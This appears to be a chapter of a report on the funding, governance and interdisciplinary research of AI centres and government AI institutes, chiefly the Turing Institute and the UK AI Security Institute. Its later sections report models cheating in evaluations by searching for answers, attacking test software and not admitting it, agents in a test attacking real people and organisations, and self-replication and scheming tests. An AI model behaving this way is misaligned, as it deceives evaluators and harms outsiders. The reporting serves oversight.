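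The Turing Institute also appoints its own staff. In October 2026 it advertised a permanent post for a senior scientist, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year. The institute's board chooses the chief executive, but the government has said a lot about what the chief executive should do.

### How long the money lasts

CFI began with one of the longest grants in the field. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave £10 million for a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* described a programme for the next decade. The grant therefore averages about £1 million a year, a modest sum for four universities,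 but its length leaves time for slow projects.

CFI was still operating in 2026, and its staff list included a director of admissions and a postgraduate coordinator, so teaching is now part of its work. The list doesn't show how much of its income comes from students. The Leverhulme Trust has also backed a newer centre on a similar subject, the Centre for Algorithmic Life at Durham. The trust selected it in 2025 for up to £10 million over ten years, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre* (2025).

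CHAI received about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2016 and about $11.4 million in 2021, each over five years. Open Philanthropy has also been one of GovAI's main supporters, and it was FHI's largest donor. A change of mind at this one foundation could therefore have hurt all three organisations.

| Body | Who controls appointments | Main funding |
|---|---|---|
| CSER | Cambridge | Gifts and grants, often for short posts, and now some teaching |
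| CFI | Cambridge | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, planned for ten years |
| CHAI | Berkeley's departments, for professors | Five-year grants from Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | GovAI | Grants from foundations |
| Turing Institute | Its board and executives | Mostly government, including £100 million over five years |

An institute with a long grant can still have insecure funding. The Turing Institute won £100 million in 2024, but the following year a minister made further investment depend on a change of direction.

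### One piece of research from each

CFI's work on animal intelligence easily passes the removal test, because it needs psychology to design the tasks and machine learning to build the systems that attempt them. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020), Crosby, Beyret and colleagues adapted experiments on animals into tasks for AI systems in a simulated arena. In one kind of task, food rolls out of sight behind a wall, and the system has to look for it. Psychologists have spent decades designing such tasks so that an animal can't succeed through a simpler trick, such as always turning left.

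A good example from CHAI is *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield. Engineers often train an AI system by giving it a score to maximise, but they can't foresee every situation in which a high score would be harmful. Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts, which can't cover every eventuality. A removal worker whose contract mentions only boxes still knows not to knock over a vase, because law and custom fill in what the contract leaves out. The paper proposes that AI systems will need something like law and custom to fill in what the score leaves out.

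The paper integrates the two fields because its argument depends on both. How much it achieves is less clear, since it offers a way of thinking about the problem and some research directions, but not a system that avoids the vase.

GovAI is well known for work on regulating AI through computing power, but its *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, is broader. It proposes safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to report to regulators, and ways of enforcing both, possibly including licences. These proposals rest on technical claims: that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities spread quickly to other models. If developers could predict and control what a model would do, there would be much less reason to inspect it before release.

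The proposal therefore would not work without computer science research, although its authors mostly cite that research rather than add to it. By Boix Mansilla's stricter standard, it uses the field's findings more than the field's ways of thinking. Several authors worked at companies that the rules would cover. They knew how developers build and release models, but their employers could benefit if licences kept smaller competitors out.

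Shahar Avin of CSER and Amadae wrote a chapter on machine learning and nuclear weapons for a 2019 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The subject calls for integrating disciplines, because anyone claiming that AI makes nuclear war more likely needs to explain both how the software can fail or be attacked and how governments behave when they no longer trust their warning systems. But Amadae didn't join CSER until 2025, so her membership can't have led to the chapter.

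The Turing Institute's Project Bluebird worked with Britain's air traffic service on an AI system to direct aircraft. According to the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), it was the first such system able to control a section of airspace in live trials. The review is by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that provides the institute's core funding. The project is transdisciplinary in the OECD's sense, and it probably passes the removal test. A machine learning team alone could keep simulated aircraft apart, but it would know little about what controllers and pilots need to work safely with the system.

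### How structure affects speed and publication

These examples fit what one would expect from each centre's structure. CHAI's students need papers at computer science conferences to get jobs, which favours results that machine learning reviewers can check. CFI spans several disciplines, so it has more room for psychology or history, but its members must still publish work that some academic field respects. GovAI can put a report on its own website as soon as it is ready.

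If a government allows eight weeks for comments on a draft AI law, GovAI can assign three people to the task the next morning. A doctoral student at CHAI who did the same work might miss a conference deadline, and an employer in computer science would probably care more about the missing paper than about the comments. The drawback of GovAI's speed is that it can publish reports without outside approval. The same was true of FHI in its later years, although GovAI publishes far more of what it writes for officials.

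The Turing Institute is large, but some government departments told EPSRC's panel that it couldn't always respond in the way or at the pace they needed, even though it had placed staff inside departments. The panel thought that advising government required different staffing from research. It also worried that the institute had no single process for checking the quality of the advice and technology it gave to others.

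The founders' interests may explain as much as the structures do. Stuart Russell would probably have written about machine learning anywhere, and GovAI was already working on policy while it was part of Oxford. GovAI is the most informative case because the same team moved from one structure to another. Somebody could compare its reports from the three years before and after the move to see whether it published faster or hired from more disciplines. But interest in AI policy grew so quickly after 2021 that some of the change would have happened at Oxford too.

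### What reviewers found at the Turing Institute in 2023

The Turing Institute is the only one of the five with a detailed public review. EPSRC ran the review between May and December 2023, with a chair, six external members and one of its own advisers. They read documents from the institute and interviewed its staff, partners and critics.

The panel praised the institute's research and said interdisciplinary work was a main benefit of having such an organisation. It singled out Living with Machines, a programme that combined technology research with the humanities. It also praised the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which brings researchers and policymakers together, and a laboratory that the institute ran with the Royal Statistical Society to answer the government's questions about COVID-19. The panel said universities could not easily have delivered such work through ordinary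 grants.

Other people doubted that the institute added much. Some told the panel that a single university could have done the same research, or that the institute competed with universities for grants. The panel also heard the opposite view and didn't settle the matter. It could have asked for a list of projects that universities had tried and failed to get funded, as some evidence of what would have happened without the institute. Instead, its judgement rested heavily on interviews with people who had a stake in the answer.

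The panel was much more definite about how the institute was run. The institute's founding agreement gave each board member a veto, which made decisions slow and gave the founding universities too much influence, even though they no longer contributed core funding. Vetoes let any one university block a change that would help all the others, though universities might want them to keep control of their money and staff. The panel advised the government's research funders not to copy this model without understanding its effects.

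The panel also criticised EPSRC. For the previous couple of years, the institute had received its core funding one year at a time, so it couldn't start longer programmes without taking a serious risk. The panel recommended at least five years of funding and no less than £15 million a year. In return, the institute had to reform its governance, explain its new strategy, and produce business and financial plans. The auditors and the panel had both struggled to work out how the institute had spent its core funding.

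The panel thought the work on ethics needed closer links with the rest of the research, a criticism that matters particularly for an interdisciplinary institute. The panel suggested that the institute build any ethical insight about a technology into the programme developing it.

The chief executive, Jean Innes, welcomed the review. She said that by March 2024 the institute had rewritten its constitution to meet the condition on governance, which she called the most crucial of the four.

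### The dispute over defence

The Turing Institute's new strategy covered defence, the environment and health. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, saying that defence and national security should come first. Kyle suggested changing the leadership team and said that further government investment would depend on delivering this vision, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

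At the end of 2024, 93 staff at the Alan Turing Institute signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leadership. About 50 of its more than 400 employees later learned that they might lose their jobs, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. Whistleblowers also complained to the charity regulator that the leaders were misusing public money and failing to deliver the institute's mission.

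Innes and Gurr replied publicly on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the work on defence and called it their duty "at this time of national need". They also said they would continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's aims and interested private funders (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). The institute therefore accepted most of what Kyle wanted but tried to keep part of its earlier strategy. Innes announced her resignation in September.

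Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, complained in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* that the government was using defence research as cover for a failing institution. He did not object to defence research itself. But the head of Palantir UK, whose company supplies software to the armed forces, told the BBC that the change was a good idea because Britain was in an arms race.

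Most of the cuts that followed Kyle's letter were coming anyway. In April 2025, three months before the letter, the Alan Turing Institute's chief scientist had said that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* connects the letter with the closure, completion or spinning out of 78 projects. The letter may have affected which projects survived, and it probably affected what replaced them, such as a new mission to defend energy and transport systems against cyberattacks.

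A government is entitled to decide what research it pays for, and some defence research needs access to secrets that a university can't easily handle. But the institute was also supposed to be independent. EPSRC's panel said that a national institute should be free of vested interests, and warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation. If the armed forces bought an unreliable AI system, an institute that depended on defence money would find it awkward to say so.

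Kyle also wanted the institute to depend less on government funding from 2026–27. That seems at odds with the demand to concentrate on defence. Charities and companies that would pay for health research may have little interest in protecting military networks, and the government is the most obvious customer for that work.

### The institute's 2026 reviews

In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees EPSRC, published the conclusions of an independent midterm review of the Alan Turing Institute. The reviewers found scientific excellence but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted the institute to reinstate outside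 scientific advice and give key stakeholders seats on the board.

Less than three years earlier, EPSRC's panel had supported a strategy with three missions. The new reviewers may have had good reasons for preferring one mission, since an institute that spreads £20 million a year of core funding too thinly may do nothing well. But their main recommendation matched what the minister had already asked for, so it isn't strong independent evidence that he was right.

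The verdict on value for money is hard to interpret. One recommendation was that the institute and EPSRC agree on a framework for measuring value for money, which suggests they didn't yet have a satisfactory one. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether the institute produced too little research, charged too much for it or worked on the wrong subjects.

UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026 and promised an independent assessment. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. Seven months is long enough to write a better plan and change a board, but too short to show that the research has improved.

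### Assessments by donors and outside analysts

The smaller centres used to get a different kind of scrutiny from potential donors. From 2016 to 2021, the pseudonymous writer Larks published a yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and on related forums. Larks read the papers each organisation had produced that year and compared them with its budget. Larks also compared each organisation's savings with its planned spending to see how urgently it needed donations.

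Larks sent many of the organisations drafts of the sections about them, so they could correct mistakes before publication. In some years the reviews gave the final choice of charity in a simple code, so that readers could make up their own minds first. This was admirably careful for something one person did in their spare time. Larks also seems to have read much more of the research than a panel relying on documents and interviews normally would. But the reviews were one person's judgement, and Larks didn't check the proofs or rerun the experiments. Larks also gave most weight to preventing human extinction, so a good paper from CFI on how newspapers portray robots would have counted for little.

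Nuño Sempere's *Shallow Evaluations of Longtermist Organizations* (2021) tried to be more quantitative by working out what one would need to know to put a number on the impact of several organisations, including CSER. For a research centre, that might include how many officials read a report, how likely they were to act on it and how much the action would reduce a risk. Sempere didn't arrive at figures that could rank the organisations, because too many of these quantities were unknown and there was no common unit of comparison. The attempt was still useful because it showed that the missing information was mostly about what happened after publication.

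CSER gave the same readers its own account in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, one of a series of updates on its research, its influence and its efforts to build the field. Such reports help donors find out what a centre has been doing, but the centre chooses what to include, as it does in impact case studies.

These assessments are now too old to be of much use for judging the centres in 2026. CSER has changed director at least twice since Sempere wrote about it, and GovAI has left Oxford. Later work by outside analysts has taken a different form. In 2023 and 2024, Gavin Leech and colleagues published "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety, which list the main lines of research and who is working on them. They are a better guide to the field than to any one centre, and they leave out most governance work.

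Donors still assess organisations, but mostly before making a grant and for their own use. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a fund that was still making grants in October 2026. It considers what would happen without the grant, whether other donors have left a gap, how strong the organisation is and whether the work could spread dangerous information. These are sensible criteria, and many academic evaluations omit the first. The fund also favours trusted partners, which saves time but makes it harder for an unknown centre to be considered.

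Personal trust matters to individual donors too. One of CSER's supporters learned of it through his friend Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded it, according to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*. Rees's reputation is some evidence that the centre is serious, but not an evaluation of its research.

There seems to be no published independent evaluation of CSER, CFI, CHAI or GovAI comparable to the reviews of the Turing Institute. The Leverhulme Trust and Open Philanthropy presumably examined the centres they funded closely, and Open Philanthropy's second grant to CHAI suggests that it was satisfied. But a foundation that already shares a centre's priorities isn't an independent judge of that centre. Even the Turing Institute's reviewers did not measure whether its papers combined disciplines, so nobody can say which of the five combines them best.

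## How government AI institutes combine disciplines and what they publish

Governments set up AI institutes to answer practical questions, such as whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Answering that takes both machine learning researchers and biologists. The UK's AI Security Institute, which describes itself as the world's largest government team in this field, has clearly integrated disciplines in its persuasion research and some of its model tests. Its most sensitive work is much harder to judge, because outsiders can't see the tests and the models sometimes cheat on them.

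### How the UK institute divides its work

The UK government founded the Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the Institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute's researchers still study some subjects that few people would call security, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

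The Institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and broke up the department. Responsibility for the Institute then moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Cyber policy went to a different department, and The Record reported that this separated it from AI security for the first time. The split may not affect the Institute's tests much, because the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps design them, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

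The government pledged £240 million for the Institute in its 2025 spending review, according to Out-Law News. At £66 million a year, that would last about three and a half years. The £120 million announced in October 2026 is on top of the £240 million.

The AI Security Institute's leaders have included a former chief AI officer of GCHQ and Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team. Leung became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Institute also hires specialists in cybersecurity, biology and the social sciences, but it is not clear how many of its roughly 100 technical staff belong to each discipline.

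The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, divides most of the work by risk instead of discipline. Six areas cover cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, autonomous systems, effects on society, and influence over people's beliefs. Other staff work on problems that all six share, such as measuring a model's abilities accurately. This gives a biologist and an engineer the same question to answer, which the Premature Birth Center failed to do when it grouped people by method. But some risks belong to more than one area. Online fraud, for example, is a crime that depends on persuasion and sometimes on hacking.

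Being part of the government also makes some expertise harder for the Institute to use. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff, and security clearance rules can stop experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. For example, a biologist at the Institute could be excluded from a classified meeting about a biological threat.

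### From access to report: testing a model's hacking skills

The Institute can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions memoranda of understanding between the UK government and Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the Institute. Developers may also let the Institute switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it can see what the model can do without them.

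Security specialists help design the test. They work with the National Cyber Security Centre and other partners to describe attacks that would cause serious harm, such as one on a power network. They then work out which skills a model would need to carry out or assist each attack, and the Institute builds tasks to measure those skills. An engineer working alone might have started from existing hacking puzzles, which might reveal little about a model's ability to help attack a power network.

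In a typical task, the model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The easiest tasks require less than a year of human experience, and the hardest require more than ten years. The Institute also simulates whole networks, in which a model must complete a long sequence of steps.

Machine learning specialists then try to get the model's best possible performance. They give it suitable tools and enough computing power, because the Institute has found that limits on computing power change how capable a model appears. Without this work, a low score might only mean that the testers used the model badly.

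Automated tests still tend to miss what a skilled attacker could do with a model. Teams of cyber and AI specialists therefore work with the model directly and measure how much human help it needs to finish a task. Suppose a model steals a password but doesn't try it on a second machine. An automated test would record a failure, but a security specialist could give one hint and find that the model completes the rest of the attack. The second result is more relevant to a government worried about human attackers.

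Finally, staff check the test records and report to the developer and to officials. The public may get a short summary. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that the model was one of the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

This kind of evaluation needs both disciplines. Without security specialists, the score would have no clear connection to real attacks, and without machine learning specialists, it could be far too low. However, the two fields are close, so their specialists can probably collaborate more easily than engineers and lawyers can.

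### What biologists and behavioural researchers add

The AI Security Institute's biologists have changed its tests in several ways. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on chemistry and one on biology. People with doctorates or equivalent experience also answered them, and scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. A model that scored 45 per cent in biology would therefore have beaten the experts, although its score would look mediocre without that comparison. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than the experts in biology, which implies a score of about 61 per cent.

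A model that answers questions correctly may still be unable to help in a laboratory, so the Institute asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Language models then mark the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. Staff have checked some of the protocols in a laboratory to make sure the marks are meaningful. A computer scientist would find it hard to notice that a fluently written protocol had left out a vital step.

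The Institute also tested whether models help non-scientists write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. (This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 per cent of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model group would have.) Comparing the two groups, a method from behavioural research, shows how much of the danger comes from the model and how much was already online. Writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out, so the result doesn't show that beginners could produce a virus.

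### Methods from nuclear safety and animal research

The team that studies autonomous systems borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the failures that could have caused it. The team has similarly broken down an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet into smaller skills, such as stealing its own files without detection, and built 50 tasks to test them. The team could run these tasks without safety engineering, but it would be less able to tell which skills it had forgotten to test. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

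Researchers at the Institute have also used the standards of behavioural science to criticise AI research. In July 2025 they examined tests for "scheming", in which an AI secretly does things that people don't want. They said many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. They compared the tests with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language, when scientists sometimes read too much into a few striking examples. The argument requires knowledge of both fields and is useful to anyone designing such a test. It also applies to some of the Institute's own methods. Expert probing, for example, is harder to repeat than a randomised experiment because two experts may probe a model in quite different ways.

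### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The Institute's research on persuasion is its best public example of combining disciplines. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants said how far they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers compared those whose chatbot tried to persuade them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

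They also varied how the chatbot argued, instructing it, for example, to provide facts and evidence, tell stories, or appeal to the listener's moral values. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point.

The team used machine learning to change the chatbots themselves. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

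The study combines political science with machine learning in the way described earlier, so it passes the removal test. Its finding about small models also matters for policy, because restricting access to the largest models wouldn't keep persuasive AI away from people who want to misuse it.

### The contest with debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether AI could beat skilled people at persuasion. The study, which first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three experiments were about UK policies and one was about giving to charity. The conversations were typed, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

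To find good human persuaders, the team held a tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and hired professional canvassers from a fundraising company. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them in advance. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
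|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance. (The last row compares them with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows pool three experiments.)

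The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI seems to win mainly by supplying more information, although the restriction changed both the length and the speed of its replies.

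In the charity experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6p. This is evidence about behaviour as well as opinions, but people may be more careful with larger sums or with money they have earned elsewhere.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid, and few people outside a study would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot.

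This study combines disciplines less than the earlier one did. The researchers gave instructions to commercial models but didn't retrain them, so most of the design comes from social science. Hackenburg, who works at both the Institute and Oxford, designed all four experiments with advice from three colleagues, then ran the experiments and analysed the results. Combining the disciplines therefore depended largely on one person who knew both fields, as in many of the single-author reports at the Future of Humanity Institute.

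It's also less clear that the research needed a government institute. A university team could have used the same commercial models, but would rarely get to test an unreleased model with its filters off. The Institute's money and engineers probably made the studies larger and faster.

### Public reports and free software

The Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could finish, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 the Institute thought it was doubling faster. Testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as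 another released six months earlier.

The report is multidisciplinary, like the edited volume on AI risk described earlier, although many of the tests behind its chapters are integrated. It describes overall trends and avoids comparing particular models or developers, so it is useful to a minister who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but much less useful to a hospital deciding which model is safe to buy.

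The Institute's free software may be more useful to other researchers. In 2024 the Institute released Inspect, a program for building and running tests of language models, and it has since added tools that test models' cyber skills and whether people can control an AI that tries to misbehave. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) calls Inspect "an international reference point", and Beaumont says that governments, companies and academics use it. Neither gives figures for its use. Shared software makes it easier for social scientists to test a model without an engineer's help, but they still have to judge whether their question is sensible.

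### Sixty grants from many disciplines

The Institute also pays for outside research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The project's funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a board helped to choose 60.

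The UK government invited applications to *The Alignment Project*, promising to foster "interdisciplinary collaboration" and offering grants that typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The 60 winning projects come from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but each could still be working separately within its own discipline.

The projects differ in how much they combine disciplines, as three examples show. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Part of their work looks integrated because it depends on the fact that engineers can make an AI forget, which creates options that economists don't have when they study people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. It is hard to say whether their work would need any discipline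 other than machine learning, even if the idea came from elsewhere. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI that separates facts from opinions and checks its own hypotheses. This project could benefit from philosophy or psychology but doesn't obviously need either.

The Institute assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. It didn't assess how applicants would integrate their disciplines, which counts for a fifth of the score for interdisciplinary proposals at the Flemish funder FWO. The fund is therefore better described as multidisciplinary than interdisciplinary. That may be sensible, since a mathematician who can solve an important alignment problem shouldn't have to work with a sociologist to get funded. But a funder that wants economists and engineers to work together would have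 to ask them how they plan to do it.

Funding the same teams again would also help, because people who have already worked together seem to lose less time to their differences. In February the Institute said applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the Institute expected to offer other academic grants.

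OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also funders. The Institute tests models from some of the companies that support its grants. This doesn't show that the money has influenced any test, but an independent reviewer would want to know who could veto a project that might embarrass a funder.

### The US, Singapore and Canada

The US placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. This placement suits work on common procedures that companies can adopt, while the UK institute's position near the Prime Minister suits briefings on new threats.

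The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to share research and access to models, and later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed US models. Joint tests let each institute check the other's results, which is especially valuable when nobody else can see the tasks.

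In 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre can draw on academics from across the university, but it probably shares some of the problems that Oxford and Cambridge had with departments, hiring and careers.

Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It divided the research between the government's National Research Council and CIFAR, an organisation that funds academics at many universities. Both the Canadian institute and CIFAR support the Alignment Project. Funding outside researchers lets Canada draw on many disciplines without hiring people in each. But a body that mainly awards grants has to wait for biologists and engineers to apply together, while a manager at the UK institute in London can put a biologist on an engineering team.

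| Institute | Main setting | Likely advantage | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Centre of government | Specialists can work in one team | Secrecy and clearance |
| US | Standards agency | Tests can become common procedures | Social questions may get less attention |
| Singapore | University | Access to academics | Departmental careers |
| Canada | Research council and academic grants | Many universities can take part | Disciplines may stay apart |

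The advantages and difficulties in the table follow from how each institute is organised. There seems to be no study comparing how well their research combines disciplines.

### An international network with a new name

These institutes also belong to a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By December 2025 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont says the new name reflects a commitment to rigorous evidence. The new name also omits the word "safety", which the UK and US had already dropped from the names of their own institutes.

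Governments that disagree about regulation can still work together on measurement. They can agree on how to test whether an AI leaks private data without agreeing on the penalty. In July 2025 members published a joint exercise on testing AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber risks, and in 2026 they met in Seoul to work on best practice. But narrowing the focus to measurement could leave less room for lawyers and philosophers, since deciding how much leakage is acceptable isn't a measurement problem.

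### What outsiders can't check

The UK institute says it can't publish all its methods and aims. Its research agenda leaves out the details of its work on dangerous uses of science, and it keeps high-risk test questions secret. This secrecy is reasonable because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may itself contain useful instructions. But outside biologists can't tell whether the questions were relevant or the marking was fair.

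The persuasion studies are easier to check. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues released the data and code behind their results, along with 24 example conversations. They withheld the other transcripts because these contain personal information and could help someone train a more persuasive model. The closest equivalent for the weapons research would be to let outside scientists with security clearance examine a random sample of tests.

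Access to models is also voluntary. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a minister said that the Institute had early access because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. This arrangement is fragile because the Institute's research may embarrass a developer. Limited access has already affected some results. When the Institute studied how models reason about cheating, it left out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

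### Models that cheat in tests

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its limits, to reach a goal by a shortcut. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the testing software itself. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the study sometimes tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of its attempts.

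Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. If a model appears to solve 50 of 100 tasks but found ten of the answers online, its real score is at most 40. Asking models whether they cheated doesn't solve the problem, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Many also cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

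The Institute used another language model to search for cheating, and says staff manually review the records behind its published capability results. As far as it knows, no cheating in those results went undetected. Outsiders can't easily verify this, and the Institute says its automated search may miss some cases.

Models may also detect that they are in a test. In April 2026 the Institute reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the organisation running it, inferred one operator's identity, and reconstructed part of its research history. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would elsewhere. Some errors therefore make models look more dangerous than they are and others less, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

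A few days after the report on cheating, the Institute had a serious incident of its own. It had given AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for a cyber test. From 25 to 28 July, the agents tried to attack real people and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that such an accident had "happened again" and quotes the Institute's technical report, which lists 19 instances of unauthorised action in 122 attempts at two challenges. The attacks failed, and the Institute knows of no real harm. According to the AI Security Institute's own account, it discovered the problem when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

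The Institute deserves credit for publishing this, and in October it also described its new security measures and analyzed why one model had misbehaved. But the agents had been active for about three days before anyone noticed. Realistic tests can themselves create risks, so the people who want realism shouldn't be the only ones deciding how realistic the tests should be.

### Scrutiny by Parliament

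Most official descriptions of the Institute come from the government that funds it. The department's annual report for 2025–26 calls it the world's leading government capability in AI safety and security research, citing the number of models tested, staff hired and agreements signed. These figures measure its activity. The report lists the Institute under an aim called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the percentage of adults who have recently encountered potentially harmful content online. That percentage could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the Institute.

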